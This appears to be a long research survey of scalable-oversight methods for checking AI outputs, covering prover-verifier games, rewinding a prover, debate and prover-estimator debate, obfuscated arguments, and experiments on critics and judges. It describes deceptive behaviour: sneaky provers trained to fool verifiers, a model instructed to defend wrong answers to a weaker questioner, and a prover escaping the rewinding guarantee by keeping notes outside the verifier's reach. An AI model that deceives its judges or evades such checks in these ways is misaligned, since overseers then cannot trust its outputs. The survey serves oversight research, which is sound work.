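In the experiment, the solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained by a method close to the 2024 one answered only 22.3% correctly. Kim and Lee note that this prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of the gap.

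These figures show that the tax disappeared, but they don't show that the solutions became easier to check, since a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also lose no accuracy. There is less evidence that checking became easier. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They used Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, and a verifier about a fifth of its size, a much smaller size gap than in the 2024 work.

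Both games need problems with known answers for training. The reward change would need a reliable test of correctness, and the translator would have to rewrite only the trace, not the code.

### Rewinding the prover

Unlike a trained verifier, the single-proposer scheme from Chen and colleagues offers a mathematical guarantee, provided the computation is robust to a few wrong answers. The verifier's running time still grows with the size of the computation in the version that holds against any cheating prover, though a faster version relies on cryptography. Chen and colleagues also handle oracles with a strict algebraic form, such as a database encoded as a low-degree polynomial. This case takes only one query and doesn't require the computation to be robust, but human judgement has no such form.

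Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the verifier's work by using the developer's control over the machine that runs the model. The verifier can save the model's state and restore it later, and the model then has no memory of anything that happened in between. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records the value of every gate, including the answers it attributes to the oracle. It encodes this record in a longer form, chosen so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places.
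2. The verifier saves the prover's state at that moment.
3. To read one position of the encoding, the verifier restores the saved state and asks for that position. It does this again for each position it wants.
4. The verifier uses these positions to test whether the record is consistent and ends in the claimed output. It also puts a random sample of the recorded questions to the real oracle.

The prover never has to send the record or commit to it cryptographically. Because the verifier rewinds it between answers, the prover cannot adjust one answer to fit another, just as the independent copies in doubly-efficient debate cannot. It can therefore do no better than if it had fixed the whole record in advance. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. If the prover is an AI agent that can write to files or send messages, the verifier would have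 to rewind those systems too or block access to them.

Guan and colleagues measured running times on a task based on the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took the majority vote of its predictions. The table gives median results, with running times as multiples of the time needed to do the computation directly.

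| Oracle calls in the computation | Oracle calls by the verifier | Direct computation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 μs | 46.2× | 117× |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 238 μs | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 953 μs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

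The verifier begins to save time at about seven million oracle calls. At the largest size it saves nearly 14 milliseconds, while the prover takes 0.9 seconds, about 60 times as long as the direct computation. This comparison favors the direct computation, because the classifier's answers were computed beforehand and each call was only a table lookup. If each call required running a model or asking a person, the reduction from 67 million calls to 80 would matter far more than the overhead.

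The number of calls the verifier makes depends on how robust the computation is. Here, about 31% of the oracle's answers could be wrong without changing the vote. The verifier needs enough samples, t, to make (1 − 0.31)<sup>t</sup> smaller than 2<sup>−41</sup>, which takes about 76 samples. If the computation tolerated only 1% wrong answers, the verifier would need about 2,800.

Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The experiment therefore measures how much work the protocol takes on a task that could be done without it. They also chose images on which the vote was robust, and did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although a real model's state has to be copied at each restore.

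The protocol also assumes that an honest prover knows the oracle's answers exactly. When the oracle stands for human judgement, though, a model would have to predict what people would say. If it mispredicted 1% of the answers, it would get through 76 checks without a mismatch only about 47% of the time, so the verifier would reject more than half of its correct results.

Rewinding compares more favorably with cryptographic proofs. On an ordinary hashing computation, its prover ran about twice as fast as the prover in Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system. Cryptographic proof systems need a wide safety margin because a cheater working offline can retry until it gets lucky. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier observes it.

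### One model and a human reader

Most people who use a language model cannot rewind it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol for a person questioning a single model. In its example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the conference organiser lists every requirement, for example that no speaker has overlapping sessions. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails.

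Suppose there are J requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c. A schedule with a conflict then passes a round with probability at most 1 − c/J. The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by 1 − c/J after every pass. If the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, no matter how the model answers.

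Random checks are a poor way to look for a single conflict in a list that the organiser could read in full. With 100 requirements, 90% reliable checking and δ = 5%, acceptance takes 332 passed random checks. Reading the whole list twice takes only 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes are independent, misses a single conflict 1% of the time.

They work much better when one small check can expose an error anywhere. To check that C is the product of two matrices A and B, a person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Using assumed rates of human error, the paper bounds the chance of accepting a wrong product at 3.3% for five such checks, compared with 6.2% for multiplying the matrices in full. But each additional check gives the person another chance to make a mistake and reject a correct product.

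The paper does not test the protocol on people. In its simulations, a second language model played the human, but it chose its own questions instead of making random checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. This rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model, though the difference could be chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, Sonnet was not instructed to deceive, but Haiku still accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, accepting 37% of the wrong initial answers and 74% of the right ones. Questioning a model gives little protection if the questioner cannot check the replies.

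### When to pay the proposer

Whether to use spot checks depends on how many errors a false claim must contain. Suppose a record has n steps and a false conclusion requires at least w of them to be wrong. About 3n/w random checks will catch a false claim 95% of the time. Reading everything takes n checks, so sampling saves the judge work only if w is well above 3. The number of random checks depends only on w/n, the share of steps that must be wrong. If that share stays fixed as the record grows, the judge needs no more checks, while a challenger has to search longer.

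The work saved for the judge also has to justify the proposer's extra computation. Sixty times the original computation is far more than a second provider would need to repeat the job, so hiring one is more economical if the developer can count on one of the two being honest. Rewinding is worth the extra computation when nobody else can be trusted and the judge's time is scarce.

Training for readability is mostly done once, while a challenger has to search every new claim. The training therefore suits large volumes of similar work with known answers to train on. Going by the 2024 results, a developer gives up about 20 correct answers in every 100 and avoids a near-doubling of reviewers' mistakes. That is worthwhile if approving a wrong answer does much more harm than failing to get a right one. A separate translator would avoid that loss and add only a second round of writing, if people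 do find the translations easier to check.

For the payment change, w is 1, so spot checks save almost nothing. A readable trace would let the engineer more quickly settle a dispute over step 700, but a critic would still have to find that step.

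## How much computing the challenger needs when errors are hidden

Finding the error at step 700 is tedious but not difficult, since a critic that checks all 1,024 steps is certain to reach it. Other arguments are far too large to check in full. A proposer can build one of these so that only a full check would show where the error is, and the proposer may not be able to locate it either.

### Debates about icebergs and train tracks

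*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the 2018 debate game. They debated physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had scored full marks on a critical-reasoning test but had missed at least one easy physics question, so they could follow an argument without knowing the answer.

Dishonest debaters first relied on ordinary tricks, such as dodging questions or changing what a word meant mid-debate. The researchers added a rule to counter each trick. For example, debaters had to state explicit claims, and a teammate who had not seen the later exchange answered questions about what a statement meant.

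Barnes and Christiano found no rule against obfuscated arguments, and they give a general recipe for making one. To defend a wrong answer, the debater picks a related subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true. It then asserts that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer. One of these assertions must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

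When nobody can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, an honest opponent can only reply that each assertion has a small chance of being wrong. The judge sees a complicated argument in which almost any part checks out. A long honest argument looks much the same, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about it. The judge therefore can't reject obfuscated arguments on the basis of this complaint without also rejecting long honest ones.

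The honest arguments in these debates were long too. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either small or robust enough to fail only when many of its parts are wrong. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. Their evidence is a set of worked cases, and nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

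### Knowing that a factor exists

In the standard mathematical example, the proposer claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, but it is actually the product of two large random primes. The proposer divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

Both sides can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is composite without revealing a factor, so both know that one of the ten claims is false. To say which one, the challenger would have to learn roughly where the factor lies. If it could do that every round, it could factor the number. RSA encryption is secure only because nobody can factor such numbers efficiently.

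Each time the challenger guesses a range, the proposer divides it into ten smaller ones. After about 300 rounds the range contains a single number, which the judge can check with one division. The debate is short, the judge's task is easy and the proposer does almost no work, but the challenger's chance of guessing the right range every time is about one in 10<sup>300</sup>.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring argument would fool a careful judge. Factoring is known to be hard, so an opponent's failure to find a factor is no evidence that none exists. In the physics arguments, judges had no such reason to be suspicious. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the proposer write out the whole argument, which for the factoring argument would mean a line for every possible factor.

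### Making the proposer find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate calls the challenger the estimator, and leaves the proposer to search for errors in the estimator's probabilities. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which corrects an error in the first preprint, the rules fix a number of levels, d, and a constant ρ that limits how fragile an argument may be. A debate then runs as follows:

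1. The proposer answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw comes out "yes" with that probability. If the draw matches the proposer's answer, the proposer earns an opening reward of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>.
2. The proposer says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
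3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, of which there are 2<sup>q</sup>.
4. A trusted draw picks one combination. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, turns it into a yes or no for the current claim, which counts as 1 or 0.
5. The proposer gains the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round, if the difference lies in the direction it named. If the difference lies in the other direction, the proposer loses that amount. If it said "about right", nothing changes hands.
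6. The proposer picks one subclaim to continue with, and the stake rises by a factor of ρ.
7. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the draw. A copy of the proposer that has seen none of the debate supplies the detail to be judged, so the proposer cannot fit that detail to the dispute.

The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains.

Suppose the estimator puts 60% on the coding model's change being correct. The coding model challenges this estimate as too low and offers a set of tests as subclaims. If the estimator gives the tests high probabilities, these may imply a 95% chance that the change is correct, and the coding model gains 0.35 times the stake on average. If the estimator gives the tests low probabilities, the coding model picks the test whose low probability is least justified, and the debate continues there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code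 reviewer who cannot find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely, and asks for more evidence.

### Why hiding the error stops paying

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither side can tell which. In the older game, a challenger that guesses picks the false subclaim one time in ten. If the proposer splits that subclaim the same way, the challenger guesses correctly at both levels one time in a hundred.

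The estimator can instead report that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then gets a 90% probability of being true, while the whole claim gets 0%. These figures are consistent because the estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims. If it treated the subclaims as independent, ten probabilities of 90% would imply a 35% chance that the whole claim was true.

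Now the proposer has to choose a subclaim. If it says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Saying 90% is too high also averages to zero. To profit, the proposer would have to know more than the estimator about where the error is. With q subclaims, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and after another round of the same method the chance is 1/q².

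The same defence works against the false claim about the prime number. The estimator runs the primality test, puts 0% on "prime" and 90% on each range being empty, and never has to factor anything. In general, its probabilities can be wrong as long as the proposer can't tell them from the truth.

### Stability

An estimator can use the same defence against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, it can insist that exactly one is false. Each of its probabilities is then off by only 10 percentage points, and an honest proposer gains little by exposing any one of these errors.

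The protocol therefore guarantees an honest proposer a reward only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. Here ρ is the same quantity as the sensitivity in the scheme by Li and colleagues. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of its trials found a benefit, and two thirds of them did. Overturning the conclusion means denying a quarter of the favourable trials, as with the two thirds of papers in that scheme's example. If the estimator can give each favourable trial at most a 1% chance of being wrong, it can give at most a 4% chance that some quarter of them are wrong together, so the stability constant is again 4. If ten trials all had to be favourable, the constant would be 10.

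The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to offset this fragility. Suppose a true claim rests on three true subclaims, any two of which would be enough, so that ρ is 1.5. The estimator gives the claim 40%, an error of 60 points. To stay consistent, it must understate each subclaim by at least 40 points, but the next round's stake is 1.5 times as large, so the smaller error carries the same penalty. If this continues for ten levels, the error shrinks to about one point while the stake grows from 0.017 to 1. The human judge then confirms the last claim, and the estimator loses 0.010, more than the 0.007 it saved by understating the original claim.

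### What the first preprint got wrong

The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones (conditional probabilities). The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own (marginal probabilities). Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the old definition led to an error in the main theorem, and that Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error.

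The case of three subclaims, any two of which are enough, shows why the definition matters. Suppose the estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of 90%. If it treats their failures as independent, the conclusion gets about 97%. If it instead assumes that subclaims fail only in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs failing 5% of the time, each subclaim still gets 90% but the conclusion gets only 85%.

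Once the first subclaim has failed, this estimator gives the second only a 50% chance of being true, an error of 50 points. The old definition considered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right, so it ignored this one and made arguments look more stable than they were. But the proposer can rarely exploit this error, because the first subclaim fails in only 10% of draws.

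Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that, under this requirement, an estimator with 90% confidence in each subclaim should have, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. Errors would then halve at each level. Under the corrected definition, no argument can achieve this, because an estimator can always assign a 10% probability to all the subclaims failing together, which leaves at most 90% for the main claim. The stability constant therefore cannot fall below 1, and if it is above 1, the honest proposer's guaranteed reward shrinks with every added level.

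### The two halves of the theorem

The corrected proof gives these guarantees:

- **Completeness:** suppose the proposer can answer every subclaim correctly and can split the claim in a ρ-stable way. An honest proposer then earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, whatever the estimator does and however much computing it has.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy the proposer adopts, some estimator holds its average payoff to at most P/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, where P is the share of questions the proposer answers correctly and η is an error term. This holds even if the proposer's arguments are unstable.

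A proposer that always lies earns at most η, so training favours honesty if η is small compared with the honest reward. A smaller η requires a larger estimator. The estimator's size is at most on the order of q × 2<sup>3q</sup> × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. Size is the number of gates in a circuit, and each gate may run the proposer's own strategy once. The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> arises because the estimator handles every combination of subclaims, so the method suits only arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

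The soundness half proves that such an estimator exists but gives no practical way to build it. The proof starts from uniform probabilities and repeatedly corrects them wherever the proposer can tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure "cannot be run", because each correction requires the true answers. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator about as good. The proof also builds the estimator for one fixed proposer, so the estimator has to be the follower in a Stackelberg game. The paper therefore recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the proposer.

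### What "comparable" amounts to

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the honest challenger's computing as comparable to its opponent's. We can test that description by putting small numbers into the bound. The first argument in the table has ten levels, and each claim rests on three subclaims, any two of which are enough. The second is the payment trace, halved ten times, where both halves must always be right. The error term η equals the honest proposer's guaranteed reward, and the calculation uses 1 for the unknown constant in the bound.

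| Argument | q | ρ | Single steps at the bottom | Honest proposer's guaranteed reward | Bound on the estimator's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three subclaims suffice | 3 | 1.5 | 59,049 | 0.012 | 1.1 billion × n |
| Payment trace, halved | 2 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.0005 | 54 billion × n |

For a 1,000-bit question, the first bound allows about a trillion runs of the proposer's strategy. These runs replace a check of 59,049 steps. The bound for a whole debate is about ten times higher, because the estimator must produce probabilities in every round.

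Even these figures are too low, because they set η equal to the honest reward. The theorem then allows a liar to earn as much as an honest proposer, so there may be no incentive to be honest. The paper's equilibrium argument instead sets η to a fraction ε of the honest reward, which keeps the share of wrong answers below 5ε. Keeping that share below 5% means setting ε to 0.01, which makes η a hundred times smaller and the bound ten thousand times larger, or about 10<sup>13</sup> × n.

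The bound is an asymptotic upper limit with unknown constants, not a measurement. It describes how the estimator's size grows, but not how large a working estimator must be, and a trained model might need far less computing. The theorem does establish that, for given values of q, d, n and η, the estimator needs a fixed multiple of the proposer's computing even if the subclaims are as hard as factoring, whereas no such multiple existed in the older game.

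For arguments of ordinary size, though, the bound is no better than an exhaustive check. It grows by a factor of about ρ² with each level, while the number of steps at the bottom grows by a factor of q, so the estimator can beat an exhaustive check only if ρ² is less than q. The payment trace fails this condition, since ρ² is 4 and q is 2. The first argument meets it, since ρ² is 2.25 and q is 3, but for a question of 1,000 bits the bound falls below the number of steps only at about 84 levels. An argument that deep has 10<sup>40</sup> steps, and neither approach is feasible.

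### A challenger that only samples

The word "comparable" fits Li and colleagues' later scheme much better. Its challenger uses the structure of the argument to work out how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion, then picks one at random with those weights. It doesn't estimate whether any subclaim is true.

In the first argument in the table, the three subclaims get equal weight. If a claim is false, at least two of its three subclaims must be false, so a challenger who picks at random chooses a false one with probability at least 2/3. After ten levels, the challenger reaches a false step with probability at least (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 58. Running the debate 172 times catches a false claim at least 95% of the time. The proposer answers 30 subclaims per run, or about 5,200 in all.

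The guarantee also holds for every question, not only on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides (the best choice whatever the other side does), so nobody has to build a challenger to match a particular proposer. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

Some of the computing the challenger saves is replaced by work for the judge, because each run ends in a human judgement. The theorem assumes those judgements are always correct. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true steps, an honest proposer would get through 172 runs without a loss only 18% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but telling an honest proposer from a dishonest one would then take several hundred runs.

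A better scheme would have to open the black box of human judgement by reading the code behind it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a challenger could instead use its ability to solve the same problems as the proposer.

### Barnes's objections

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, and that the paper's title was a little misleading. In Barnes's view, the difficult part of the 2020 problem was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not soundness, since a judge can always ignore any argument that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate rejects both kinds of argument if they are unstable. Barnes added that it does not solve the examples in the original post.

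In a comment on the first preprint, Barnes also called the stability requirement too strong, because it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose every step must hold. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but only with a high ρ, which means a tiny reward for the honest proposer and a very large bound for the estimator.

Irving agreed that the paper should not change people's views much. He said that experiments since 2018 had lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation, and he wanted more trials with human participants and datasets designed to provoke the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and experiments that test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Irving supported that too. To stop the proposer from hiding a flaw it knows about, he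 would let the estimator, a similar model, read the proposer's thoughts or context.

How often a true claim has a stable argument is still an open question. Barnes thought it plausible that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct in practice, and that the recipe from 2020 fails under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. The honest debaters in those experiments may also have used poor tactics, and could have drawn more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without paired texts. Such a model could translate a sentence correctly and still have no compact argument to offer a judge. Barnes also hopes for a protocol that can distinguish arguments where the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, such as a proof about a primality test, from arguments where they could not, such as a list of empty ranges.

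Somebody has to decide whether independent evidence really is independent, because ten trials that share a faulty instrument can all be wrong together. The final human judgement may also be consistently biased in one direction, which Irving called a big issue that the protocol does not resolve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present their protocol as one component of a wider safety case, with many gaps left to fill.

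### True claims that lose

The protocol stays safe by rejecting some correct work. Suppose all 1,024 steps of the payment change are correct, and the rules set ρ at 1.5 with ten levels. The estimator reports exactly one wrong step but can't identify it. The coding model halves the trace ten times, the engineer confirms that the step it ends on is correct, and the estimator was therefore off by a tenth of a percentage point on that step. The coding model earns about 0.001, roughly a twelfth of the 0.012 that a stable argument would have guaranteed.

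A developer would see that payoffs had fallen below the guaranteed level, but not whether the proposer was dishonest or had made an honest but fragile argument. Raising ρ to 2 would restore the trace's guarantee, but would require the extra computing shown in the table. Alternatively, the coding model could find a different argument for the same change, with tests that overlap enough for the conclusion to hold even if a few of them are wrong. Some changes allow this, but if only one test covers the rounding rule in step 700, the estimator can undermine the conclusion by doubting that test alone.

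## Testing a critic and a judge before relying on them

The proofs behind these protocols assume a capable challenger and a judge that rules correctly. Nobody can prove that a particular language model meets either assumption, but a developer can test both on past work before, for example, letting a critic review changes to a payment system. The critic should tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone, and the judge should check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

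### Five pairings of models

Elasky and colleagues drew these two conditions from testing proposer-critic debate on 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the target grid exactly. In each of five pairings, one model served as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. The judge always saw the problem and the whole answer.

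The judge ruled on the answers under four arrangements: with the answer alone, with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy, the baseline), with the critic's opening verdict and reasons, and with a full debate that added two further rounds of speeches.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of answers the judge called wrong that were wrong with the share of all wrong answers that it caught. The score for right answers is calculated the same way. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it catches none of the wrong answers.

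The table gives errors as shares of all answers, and the last column gives the change in macro-F1, in points, from consultancy to debate.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's errors, alone | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 11% | 12% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 9% | 8% | +14.0 |
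| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 22% | 19% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 20% | 17% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 22% | −0.2 |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and any effect of debate was too small to detect. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this more obvious measure did not predict where debate would help. A critic's skill at checking doesn't help a judge who can already check the answers equally well.

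Where debate helped, it mainly reduced false acceptances, which were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than in consultancy as a share of all answers. False rejections hardly changed. The judges in these debates still accepted many of the wrong answers: 22% for Gemini, 33% for Qwen and 47% for Opus.

On these three pairings, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge. A judge is worth having if the critic might mislead it, but the critics in this experiment had no training that rewarded misleading the judge.

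Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they describe their two conditions as a well-supported hypothesis. Even if the critic's advantage were unrelated to the gains, the three pairings that gained would have had the three largest advantages one time in ten by chance. Those three pairings also involved the most capable models, which may explain part of the result.

### A critic no better than the judge

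Suppose a developer has 200 past payment changes and knows which were correct. An engineer reviewing them alone gets 30 wrong. The developer tries two critics, and each disagrees with the engineer on 24 changes.

| | Only the critic is right | Only the engineer is right | Both are wrong | Errors if the engineer follows the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 12 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Critic B | 21 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

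Critic A makes 30 errors, as many as the engineer. An engineer who follows it in every dispute corrects 12 wrong decisions, changes 12 correct ones to wrong ones, and still makes 30 errors. Reading all 200 reviews takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. Critic B's reviews take just as long to read, but following them reduces the errors to 12.

Critic A could still help, but only if the engineer can settle the disputes. If the engineer investigated all 24 and decided each one correctly, only the 18 shared errors would remain. So in principle, a critic can be useful without being more accurate than the judge, provided that it makes different mistakes and the judge can work out who is right.

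### Checking or repeating

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning to see what they did with the critic's statements. Opus recorded how often judges that reached the right verdict had done the derivation or traced the code themselves. On the three pairings that gained, judges did this at least 88% of the time in consultancy and 91% in debate. The gpt-oss judge did it 82% of the time in consultancy but 31% in debate, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked these labels, so the large drops are more reliable than the exact rates.

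One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without the critic, the larger Qwen judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and built a three-node case on which the program failed.

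The gpt-oss judge had a similar opportunity when its critic correctly warned that a program failed on an input of zero. The judge wrote a table of test cases as if the code had a special rule for zero, which it did not. It then approved the program with 99% confidence without tracing the code on that input.

### Rebuttals, prompts and better judges

Rebuttals made no measurable difference on the pairings where debate helped. The judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the critic's opening. A single critique cost between a quarter and a half as much as a full debate, not counting the cost of writing the answer. For the larger Qwen pairing, a critique cost $0.021 per problem and a full debate cost $0.059. These results apply to the use of finished models, and rebuttals may still be valuable in training.

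The gain from debate also depends on how well the judge performs without it. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own checks. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and some related instructions, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate. Under the original instructions, replacing the judge with the stronger Qwen model reduced the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

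Before adding a critic, a developer should try giving the judge better instructions, or using a better judge if it has one it trusts. Simpler instructions do not always help, though. They made the gpt-oss judge less accurate, partly because it more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format.

### Running the test

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample of the work they will handle. For the payment system, the test could run as follows:

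1. Collect past changes similar to those the critic will review, and establish independently which were correct.
2. Have the judge rule on each change without help, and count its false acceptances and false rejections separately.
3. Have the critic rule on the same changes, and list the ones on which the two differ.
4. Show the judge the critic's reasons for those disputed changes. Count how often it adopts the critic's verdict when the critic is right and how often when the critic is wrong.
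5. Compare all the results with a policy of accepting every change.

In step 4, a judge that only repeats the critic will adopt its verdict about equally often whether the verdict is right or wrong, while a judge that checks the verdict will adopt it mostly when it is right.

The sample must be large enough to reveal the critic's advantage. If the critic and judge differ on a fifth of the changes, a standard statistical test on about 130 changes has an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference in error rates, the size of the larger Qwen critic's advantage. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same probability takes about 1,700 changes.

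The labels also have to be right. In earlier experiments on the BigCodeBench benchmark, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test expected one date fewer. Both debaters followed the specification and the judge agreed with them, but the test marked the answer wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

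Step 5 guards against mistaking trust in the proposer for oversight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people without specialist knowledge to assess answers from a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue for comparing any oversight method with simply believing the model. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Opus 4.5 judging alone was wrong on 37.0% of answers, only slightly better than the 39.5% error rate from accepting every answer.

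### Hidden evidence in earlier experiments

Debate looked more powerful in earlier experiments partly because the judge could not see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), the judge answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used a similar arrangement with AI debaters. Debate beat consultancy in both because a debater could show the judge a decisive part of the passage.

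The advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where no evidence was hidden from the judge. Debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

A developer should therefore give the judge the same access in testing that it will have in use. An engineer who cannot open the payment trace gains a lot from a critic that quotes step 700. If the engineer has the trace, the critic helps only by noticing an error the engineer would have missed.

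### People and models as judges

Results from AI judges may not carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Each judge chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one statement in three short turns, and the judge chose again.

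The table shows the share of judges' choices that were correct. The AI judges in it had no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
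| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The same debaters made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently a less accurate one, though Sonnet's decline could be chance. The two had almost the same accuracy before the debate, so a judge's initial score does not show how debate will affect its accuracy. A developer has to test each judge with the critic it will be used with.

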